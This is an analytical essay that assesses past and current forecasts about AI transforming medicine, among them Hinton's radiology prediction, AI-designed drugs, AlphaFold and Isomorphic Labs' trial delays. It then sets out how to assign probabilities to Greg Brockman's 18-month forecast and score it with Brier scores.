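At a machine learning conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than they did within five years. In the version that Data Skeptic quotes, he added that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

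Gans separates Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete from his advice. The advice was bad, because American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025 and still struggled to fill jobs. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors order more of them.

The prediction itself is harder to score, because Hinton didn't say which scans he meant or how to measure "better". At five years it was false on any reasonable interpretation. The ten-year deadline was the autumn of 2026, as a commenter pointed out in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* By then AI had done very well in one important area, breast screening. A Swedish trial of over 100,000 women compared screening with and without AI, and its final results were published in early 2026. Radiologists still looked at every scan, but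 AI cut their reading work by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, though the difference could have been chance.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also put his error at about a factor of three, which would move his five-year deadline to 2031. But in June 2026, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had expected radiologists to have stopped reading scans after about five years. That is a stronger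 claim than the one he made in 2016, so his later account is not a reliable substitute for the original wording.

### The first AI-designed drugs

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering Phase 1 trials. They called it the first AI-designed drug to be tested in people and said the research had taken under 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. Andrew Hopkins, Exscientia's chief executive, told the BBC that by the end of the decade AI could potentially create all new drugs.

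The trial went ahead, so the announcement was accurate. Sumitomo dropped the drug in 2022 because the Phase 1 results did not meet its criteria. Hopkins's forecast is still open, and "could potentially" makes it almost impossible to refute. If he meant drugs that reach patients, it will fail, because most of the medicines that regulators will approve in 2030 are already in trials, and most of those were designed without AI.

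BenevolentAI's eczema drug got further. The company's software had picked out a family of proteins called Trk receptors, and its scientists made a cream to block them, hoping to relieve both itching and inflammation. In a Phase 2 trial of 91 patients, reported in April 2023, the cream was safe but did no better than placebo on either symptom. The company then cut about half its staff. Unlike baricitinib, which the company had suggested for Covid-19, the cream was not already an approved medicine, and it depended on a new and untested idea about the disease.

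Recursion, a Utah company, uses AI to study images of cells and look for compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. In its early years, it aimed to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. Its most advanced drug was REC-994, for a condition in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. After a year-long trial in 62 patients, Recursion reported in September 2024 that the drug was safe and that the clusters appeared smaller on scans of patients taking the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025. By the end of that year, regulators had approved none of its medicines.

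These two failures are weak evidence about AI, because only 29% of all medicines succeed in Phase 2, so two drugs picked at random would both fail about half the time. But they also give no sign that AI had made Phase 2 easier. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, still lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

### AlphaFold

The best example of a fulfilled promise about AI is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out a single shape in a laboratory could take years.

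DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In July 2021 it put about 350,000 predicted structures online for free and said it planned to reach over 100 million in the coming months. A year later, the collection had over 200 million. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures.

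Popular accounts still exaggerate what AlphaFold achieved. The interviewer in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026) says that scientists had mapped 1% of known proteins in 60 years and AlphaFold mapped the other 99% in about one. AlphaFold predicted those structures, and only about a third of the predictions in the 2022 release were highly accurate. But Hassabis points out that AlphaFold's output includes a confidence level for each part of a structure, so researchers know which parts to check.

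AlphaFold changed structural biology within two years, much faster than most biologists had expected. Its effect on patients is harder to find. Mahajan and Trefethen write that many drug programmes now use structure prediction and "will likely go on to benefit patients". This is a reasonable hope, but it remains a hope six years after the contest. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that AI would make significant strides in biology within 18 months would have been right. If they had added "health, and curing of diseases", as Brockman did, their only example would have been baricitinib, which did not depend on AlphaFold.

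### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet, Google's parent, founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. The company's first human trial is a good test because Hassabis has set two dates for it.

He set the first in January 2025, on a panel at Davos. Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* quotes him as hoping to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", and adding, "That's the plan." No trial began that year. At Davos a year later, he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

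In May 2026 he gave Bloomberg a different explanation. Quartz (2026) reports that he said he "misspoke" in 2025 and had been referring to pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun. He may have misspoken, but in January 2026 he had set a new date for the clinical trials, and nothing in the Reuters report suggests that he corrected the old one. Either way, what he said in 2025 turned out to be false.

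The second date, 31 December 2026, has not passed, but Isomorphic will probably miss it too. On 2 November, two days before Brockman's remark, its president, Max Jaderberg, said that its drug work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings" (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Two weeks later, Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target. He said that the regulatory submissions were on track and that he would have more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). The company's own announcement that day mentioned positive preclinical results but gave no date for a trial (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

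The company has plenty of money and good software. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts its total funding at $7.7 billion. Its design engine estimates how tightly a compound will bind, and on the hardest test cases it places a small molecule correctly about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3. But the company has not disclosed which drug it will test first. "It's humbling when rubber meets the road," Jaderberg told Fortune (2026), speaking of laboratory work.

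If the first volunteer takes a dose in January 2027 and Phase 1 lasts the usual 2.3 years, Isomorphic will finish it in spring 2029, a year after Brockman's deadline. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company is building a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year", but the FDA approves about 50 new medicines a year from the entire industry.

### Promises for the 2030s

Hassabis's most famous forecast is that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, as CBS News reported in *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, which covers his 2025 interview on *60 Minutes*. Griffin (2025) makes a stronger claim in the summary of *Google DeepMind founder says AI could cure all disease by 2035*, writing that AI "will be able to cure all diseases" in another ten years. The forecast is open until about 2035, and even then Hassabis could argue that the end of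 disease was "within reach" while many people were still ill.

He told CBS that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. But testing takes up most of those ten years. In the June 2026 interview he agreed that any AI-discovered drug would need clinical trials, yet said that searching for the drug "takes all the time". His interviewer objected that if the search took weeks and validation took ten years, a cure would still be ten years away. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Isomorphic's partner Novartis, told Fortune that AI might eventually save five years of discovery but that nobody could use it to skip safety trials in people.

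A narrower forecast will come due within Brockman's window. In September 2025, Hassabis said he would like to see discovering a medicine take months instead of years "in the next couple of years", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). Jaderberg says Isomorphic's software can already search for new molecules in days. By September 2027, outsiders should be able to ask whether Isomorphic has taken a candidate from start to finish in under a year.

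Sam Altman's forecast for 2035 is weaker than its headline. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), an interview that CNN posted on 17 May 2026, the journalist Kara Swisher reminds him of having said that AI would cure, or at least treat, most diseases by then. He replies, "Yeah. Treat, mitigate, something like that," and adds that he mostly has to go with what biologists and drug companies say. CNN probably recorded the interview in autumn 2025, since he says in it that ChatGPT is about three years old. The forecast is still open, and the result may depend on whether people count patients or diseases. Doctors can already treat or mitigate most common illnesses, so the forecast is nearly true today if people count patients. It is very ambitious if they count diseases, because most of the thousands of rare diseases have no approved treatment.

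At the White House in January 2025, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, described a future in which a blood test finds a cancer early, a laboratory sequences the tumour, and AI helps to design and make a vaccine for that one patient in about 48 hours. This hasn't happened yet, though he gave no date, so it can't be called late. Vaccines made for individual patients are already being tested. In a randomised Phase 2 trial of 157 people with melanoma, Moderna's version, given with an existing drug, cut the risk of relapse or death by nearly half compared with the drug alone. But Moderna needs about six weeks to make each vaccine. The traditional contamination test takes 14 days by itself, though faster methods exist.

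Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the most carefully argued of these forecasts. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He said this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's. The five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he meant something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it happens in 2026, the deadline for the forecast is between 2031 and 2036. The deadline will be disputed if people can't agree on when powerful AI arrived.

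### Brockman's own record

Brockman has no well-known earlier medical forecast with a date, but he has been involved in AI predictions that had one. In June 2018 OpenAI said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals at the video game Dota 2 at the game's world championship that August. Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, helped lead the project. The company warned that it might not succeed, and its system lost both its matches. The system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, eight months after the target date.

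Around New Year 2026, Brockman posted on X that the year's two big themes in AI would be businesses adopting agents and science accelerating. Both came true. 张 reports that in September he described the growth of agent use as almost vertical. That month OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. "Themes" is an even vaguer word than "strides", so the forecast is not very impressive, but it does suggest that he has a good sense of where AI is heading in the near term. Neither case is much evidence of his judgement about medicine, since OpenAI could test both systems as often as it liked without waiting for patients.

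### Which promises were late

| Source and year | Promise | Deadline | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI helps radiologists but has not replaced them | False at five years, partly true at ten |
| Recursion, early years | Treatments for 100 genetic diseases | 2025 | REC-994 abandoned, no approvals | Missed |
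| IBM, 2017 | Watson covers 12 cancers | End of 2017 | Covered 13 by 2018, with no proven benefit | Roughly kept, but of little use |
| OpenAI's Dota team, 2018 | Beat top professionals | August 2018 | Won in April 2019 | Missed by eight months |
| Exscientia, 2020 | DSP-1181 enters human trials | 2020 | Entered, then dropped in 2022 | Kept, but the drug failed |
| Hopkins of Exscientia, 2020 | AI could create all new drugs | End of the decade | No AI-discovered drug fully approved | Open |
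| BenevolentAI, before 2023 | A cream relieves itch and inflammation | None | Failed in Phase 2 | False |
| DeepMind, 2021 | Over 100 million protein structures | "Coming months" | Over 200 million after a year | Exceeded, a little slowly |
| Amodei, 2024 | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | 2031 at the earliest | Start of the clock disputed | Open |
| Ellison, 2025 | A personal cancer vaccine in 48 hours | None | About six weeks | Unfulfilled |
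| Hassabis, January 2025 | Isomorphic drugs in human trials | End of 2025 | No trial | Missed |
| Hassabis, 2025 | End of disease within reach | About 2035 | Not close | Open |
| Hassabis, September 2025 | Drug discovery in months | About September 2027 | Search in days, full process unproven | Open |
| Brockman, about New Year 2026 | Agents and faster science | End of 2026 | Both happened | True, but vague |
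| Hassabis, January 2026 | Isomorphic drugs in human trials | End of 2026 | No trial announced | Open, probably late |
| Altman, about 2025 | Treat or mitigate most diseases | 2035 | Depends on how people count | Open |

The successes are mostly at the early stages of evidence. AlphaFold excelled on a stage-one benchmark, and Exscientia quickly took a compound from first idea to first human dose, as did Insilico with rentosertib. The record is worse where success depended on patients getting better. Watson, the eczema cream and REC-994 were not shown to achieve this. Baricitinib is the exception, and it had the advantage of being an already approved drug during a pandemic.

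Isomorphic's delay is different because it came earlier, between designing a drug on a computer and giving it to the first volunteer. Companies have more control over this stage than any other, and OpenAI's partners will have to go through it too. Hassabis expected it to take 11 months from January 2025, and it has already taken 23. Hinton estimates that his own forecast was off by a factor of three. If Brockman's 18 months is too short by a factor of two or three, the strides he forecasts would arrive between November 2029 and May 2031. This is only an illustration, because two late forecasts are too few to estimate how late a third will be.

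### From mathematics to medicine

Brockman has a good reply to all this, which is that Watson and the program that chose the eczema cream's target were primitive compared with the models of 2026, which solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. If the new models are different in kind, the old ones' failures are weak evidence of how they will perform. He made this argument himself in the September podcast. When the host asked whether the Navier–Stokes result would help to conquer cancer, he answered that with this level of assistance, curing diseases and developing new drugs come more and more within reach.

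Mathematics also shows that sceptics can be badly wrong. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of AI reaching a gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at about 8% and 16% respectively. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Someone extrapolating from AI's earlier record in mathematics would have missed this, and the same could be true of medicine.

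Medical answers are harder to check than mathematical ones. One valid counterexample settled the Navier–Stokes problem, but one patient's recovery is very little evidence that a treatment works, as Sijbrandij's case shows. A model can also try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the failures within hours, whereas testing a medicine that fails in human trials takes years and exposes people to risk.

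AlphaFold is the most instructive case because it addressed a problem in biology that resembled one in mathematics. Laboratories had already measured the structure of each protein in the contest, so the judges could check a prediction at once. DeepMind could also train the program on about 170,000 known structures, which scientists had collected over half a century. Parts of medicine with many measurements and a quick way to check answers may well see similar leaps. But no database shows whether blocking a certain protein will slow Alzheimer's disease, and testing that takes years.

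Altman is more optimistic about what intelligence can do. He told Swisher that biology is enormously complex and "we are not that smart", so an intelligence a thousand or a million times greater might work out how it all fits together and explain it to us. He could be right that scientists have missed a great deal in the data they already have. Emilia Javorsky, a critic interviewed by the Center for Humane Technology, argues that the promise of superintelligence curing cancer does not withstand scrutiny, though she believes AI could be revolutionary for medicine if people build it the right way. OpenAI's newer models had hardly improved at choosing compounds on its own MedChemBench, which gives some support for caution.

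Amodei's essay has the best answer to the problem of slow trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most medicines barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. A drug that worked very well would need a much smaller one. Sample-size calculations support this. Suppose 40% of patients with a disease die within a year. A trial needs about 950 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, but only 50 or 60 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 5%. If the larger trial took the average 16 months to enrol, the smaller one could enrol in about a month at the same pace.

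Better drugs would speed up medical progress, which is the strongest reason to think the 2030s may go better than the record suggests. Investigators might also stop a trial of such a drug early if the benefit was obvious. But the work before the trial would still take time, so even a miracle drug designed on the day Brockman spoke could hardly be proven effective by May 2028.

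## Setting a probability and scoring the forecast

A medicine designed after Brockman spoke will almost certainly miss the deadline, so his forecast depends mostly on trials and tools that already existed in November 2026. To set a probability, a forecaster starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjusts it for the specific case. The base rates below come from published counts where these exist. The adjustments are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

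### The lenient reading: 99%

Under the lenient reading, one new laboratory result from anywhere in the world would be enough. If only 20 independent projects each had a 5% chance of producing one by May 2028, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success would be 64%. With 100 such projects, it would be 99.4%.

This calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, but they may share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current models are good enough at biology to give each project a 10% chance of success, and a 50% chance that they are useless. Each project's chance is still 5% on average, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds falls to 44%. Adding more projects can't raise it above 50%, because every project fails if the models are useless.

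This is a small worry for laboratory results, since AI had already produced several before Brockman spoke, including the molecule that became rentosertib. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic said in September its model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. The discovery came too early to count, but a paper that used it to correct a disease-causing mutation in cells would qualify.

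Under the lenient reading, a fair estimate is 99%, with a range from 97% to just under 100%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the judges will be unexpectedly strict. If only OpenAI's models count, 95% seems right, because one experiment with the company's new proteins in diseased cells could be enough to meet the forecast.

### The middle reading: 75%

Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, has the firmest date. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives a preliminary first-review approval rate of 76% for priority applications filed in fiscal 2024. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026 Tracker* cites a study that found a higher rate, 87%, for new molecules between 2013 and 2023. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026) reports that 85% of the new drugs approved that year succeeded at the first attempt, but this leaves out drugs that the agency turned down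 and has not approved since. The FDA sent refusal letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025, so the success rate at first review may have been closer to 70%.

Three successful Phase 3 trials justify raising zasocitinib's chance at the first review to about 80%. If the FDA refuses it in March 2027, Takeda has until about early November to resubmit and still get an answer in time. The FDA (2026) told patient groups that a further 15% to 20% of applications succeed at later reviews. Some of those take longer, so adding eight points is reasonable, for a total of 88%. However, the medicine's design relied mainly on simulation, which fails the test for AI credit, and there is perhaps a 10% chance that the judges accept it anyway.

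For the asthma antibody GB-0895, AI's role is clearer but the timing is worse. At the average pace of enrolment, its last patient would finish three weeks after the deadline, so the chance of published results in time is about 30%. Phase 3 trials succeed 58% of the time, but 75% is justified here because an older antibody has already proved that blocking the same target works. AI's involvement doesn't raise that estimate. According to ProMarket, the Boston Consulting Group also assumes ordinary Phase 3 success rates for AI-designed drugs, because they have no Phase 3 record yet.

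The calculation excludes rentosertib. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had taken the drug. But according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company expects initial results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030. That is over a year later than an estimate based on the average pace of enrolment.

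Tools for diagnosis, advice or therapy add the most to the estimate, because a trial run by anyone counts. At least two earlier trials would have met the standard. In a Taiwanese trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients, published in 2024, AI read heart tracings and alerted doctors to people at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in adults who used Therabot, an AI chatbot, than in people on a waiting list. That trial had only 210 participants. Trials that measure symptoms can be much smaller than those that count deaths or hospital stays, such as the heart failure example, which needs thousands of patients.

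If such results arrive at random about once a year, the chance of at least one in 18 months is 78%. The true rate is probably higher now, since the two remembered cases are a minimum and more trials are running. But the benefit must be new for that kind of tool in that disease, and the judges may distrust a comparison with a waiting list. The estimate here is 65%.

| Route to the middle reading | Chance it happens in time | Chance AI gets credit | Combined | Range |
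|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib wins approval | 88% | 10% | 9% | 4–24% |
| GB-0895 prevents asthma attacks | 30% × 75% | 80% | 18% | 6–40% |
| Zovegalisib slows breast cancer | 40% × 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.5–9% |
| Another medicine, new or repurposed | Judged as a whole | Judged as a whole | 10% | 5–20% |
| An AI tool improves patients' health | Judged as a whole | Judged as a whole | 65% | 40–85% |

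If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 34% for the four medicine rows alone and 77% with the tools included. But the same three judges will rule on every case, and if they are strict about one, they will probably be strict about the others, so 75% is a better estimate than 77%. The estimate falls to about 50% with every input at its lowest value and rises to about 95% with every input at its highest.

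Such a wide range is normal for this subject. In the expert panel LEAP, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter expected 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Bazir reports that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variance in the panel's forecasts.

The estimate for medicines should stay on record alongside the total. A chatbot that relieves anxiety would be a real benefit, but few people in Brockman's audience would have pictured one when he spoke of curing diseases. A new medicine would be closer to what they imagined, and the chance of one is only about one in three. If only OpenAI's models count, the chance of meeting the middle reading is perhaps 30%, nearly all of it from tools that other researchers build on those models.

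### The strict reading: 1%

In 2025, 79 new medicines reached patients worldwide, according to Roland, but the FDA has yet to fully approve one that AI discovered, and none of the five medicines with known dates is a cure. On the strict reading, the forecast therefore needs a medicine that few people are watching. A generous estimate is a 5% chance that a regulator approves such a medicine in time and a 10% chance that it is a cure, or 0.5% overall. Adding another 0.5% for new uses of old medicines and gene editing combined gives 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 3%. For OpenAI's models alone, the chance is below 0.1%.

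By comparison, the 55% that Manifold's traders gave a similar event looks far too high. That market's deadline is 20 months later, which makes success more likely but can't explain most of the gap. A cure that the FDA approves in 2029 should normally be in late trials by now, so anyone who believes the 55% should be able to name a few candidates.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability was once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the squared difference between the probability and that number. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

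In January 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 30% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-designed drug by the end of the year. The FDA didn't, so the score was 0.30 squared, or 0.09. By December the price on Manifold had fallen to 9%, which scores 0.008. The later traders had seen most of the year go by, so their better score doesn't necessarily mean they had better judgment. A fair comparison uses forecasts made on the same day.

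The score also depends heavily on how the judge resolves the question. In April 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 19% chance of "yes" on the question that its author later resolved "yes" because of GB-0895. Their forecast therefore gets a poor score of 0.66. If he had applied his rules literally, he would have resolved the question "no", and the same forecast would have scored 0.04.

Brockman gave no probability, so his forecast has no single correct score. "You're gonna see" sounds like about 95%, but he was speaking informally in a stage interview, so a listener might take it as 70%. The table shows both probabilities, along with the estimates above. It leaves out the cases where the forecast proves false on the lenient reading or true on the strict one, because both are very unlikely.

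| Forecast | Lenient true | Middle true | Middle false | Strict false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman at 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Brockman at 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Estimates above (99%, 75%, 1%) | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.0001 |

On the Brier score, where lower is better, high confidence improves a correct forecast's score slightly but makes a wrong forecast's score much worse. If the middle reading has a 75% chance of coming true, someone who says 95% will score 0.23 on average, and someone who says 75% will score 0.19. Forecasters can therefore expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

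The score doesn't reward forecasters for choosing a hard question. At 95%, Brockman would score an excellent 0.0025 on the lenient reading, but so would anyone who had noticed that such results appear all the time. Comparing him with a well-informed forecaster who spoke at the same time corrects for this. If we use the estimates above as that forecaster's, Brockman gains nothing on the lenient reading. On the middle reading, his score is better by 0.06 if the forecast comes true and worse by 0.34 if it doesn't. Even with this comparison, one forecast is too few to show whether he is a good forecaster.

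### How far to change one's mind

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is transforming medicine, meaning that it will sharply increase the number of effective treatments over the next decade. Suppose also that the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, and that approval had a 95% chance if AI is transforming medicine and an 85% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, AI is transforming medicine in 300, and the FDA approves the drug in 285 of those. It also approves the drug in 595 of the other 700. AI is therefore transforming medicine in 285 of the 880 worlds with an approval, or about 32%. Even a widely reported approval should raise the person's estimate by only about two percentage points.

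Now suppose a current OpenAI model suggests an old medicine for a disease nobody had tried it on, and by May 2028 a randomised trial shows that it saves lives. Say this had a 20% chance if AI is transforming medicine and 2% if it isn't. It happens in 60 of the 300 worlds and 14 of the 700, so the probability that AI is transforming medicine rises to 60 out of 74, or 81%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 10 to 1 for the old medicine and barely above 1 to 1 for zasocitinib. After the old medicine's successful trial, a sceptic who started at 10% should rise to 53%, and an enthusiast who started at 60% should rise to 94%.

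If no such trial appears by May 2028, the 30% should fall only to 26%, because the trial was unlikely anyway. If the FDA refuses zasocitinib, the same arithmetic cuts the 30% to 12.5%. That is too much, because the agency can turn down a good medicine over a problem at the factory, so a refusal might have nothing to do with AI. This suggests that 95% and 85% are too far apart for this medicine, and that its approval should raise the probability by even less than two points.

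### When to check

The work for December 2026 is to publish the criteria, appoint the judges and record the probabilities, each with a date. It also includes saving the public registry entries for every trial that might count, with each trial's main measure and expected end date. The definition of AI has to be final before the zasocitinib decision in mid-March 2027.

On 4 November 2027, the 12-month mark, the judges should look up every medicine and trial on the saved list, and forecasters should revise their numbers. If the middle reading has come true by then, it stays true unless the evidence is later discredited. If it hasn't, and there are still no trial results for GB-0895, the estimate should fall from 75% to a little over 40%, because only six months remain for a tool or a medicine to succeed.

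On 4 May 2028 the judges rule on each reading and calculate the scores. Some trials will have finished by then without publishing their results, so it is worth checking again on 4 November 2028. GB-0895's results are the most likely to be published between those dates. A success would not change the verdict, but it would show that Brockman was a few months early rather than wrong about the direction. Rentosertib's result is worth checking for at the end of 2029.

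### Common errors

Changing the criteria afterwards is the easiest mistake to make, but it is also the easiest to catch because anyone can compare the verdict with the dated text. A critic might hold Brockman to Telepolis.pl's version of the forecast, in which AI cures all diseases. A supporter might decide in 2028 that he had meant only discoveries in biology.

A verdict that relies on press releases can be recognized by its sources, which all trace back to the developer. When the Manifold market's creator resolved the GB-0895 question, he cited a company press release that he called "extremely confident", but a company's confidence is not a trial result. Academic counts have the same weakness. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many of the outcomes in Jayatunga's count of AI drugs came from companies' own disclosures. Companies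 also used "AI-discovered" for anything from a single step to the whole discovery process.

People who ignore failed trials report successes without saying how many medicines were tested. The count should include the eczema cream, REC-994 and less publicised failures. *AI in Drug Discovery* mentions one programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that Exscientia's DSP-1181 had a favourable safety record in Phase 1, yet its developers dropped it. It could be called a success or a failure, depending on whether the count is of safe Phase 1 trials or of medicines that moved on to Phase 2. The judges must account for every name on the list saved in December 2026, which guards against leaving out failures.

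Crediting AI with an advance just because it was used is a harder mistake to spot, since nearly every drug company will use AI for something by 2028. A good check is to ask whether the medicine would have worked just as well without it.

Sceptics tend to make the opposite mistake of dismissing real gains because they are not cures. TechSpot began its report on Brockman with "We're still waiting for AI to cure cancer". That is true, but the lack of a cancer cure would not be a reason to dismiss a trial in which AI kept hundreds of people with heart failure out of hospital.

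### The speaker's interest

Brockman helps run OpenAI, which sells AI to patients, doctors and drug companies, and hopeful talk about medicine is good for its business. TechSpot remarks that OpenAI's president will always praise what AI could do. If he would have made much the same forecast whether or not OpenAI had a promising medical result, his forecast is almost no evidence that it has one. The estimates above therefore include no increase for his confidence.

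But his interest doesn't make him wrong. He has seen unreleased models and private results that outsiders haven't, and a failed forecast with a deadline would embarrass him. Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interest. Altman has as much reason as Brockman to promise cures, so his more modest hope of a candidate within a couple of years, reported by EconoTimes, is better evidence about OpenAI's new medicines than Brockman's optimism.

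The interest matters again when the evidence comes in, because a trial that OpenAI pays for and analyses deserves closer checking than one that independent researchers run. But once the judges have checked the data, their verdict should not depend on who profits from the result. Rivals, investors who have bet against OpenAI and commentators who have built a following on scepticism also have interests, so their objections need the same checking.
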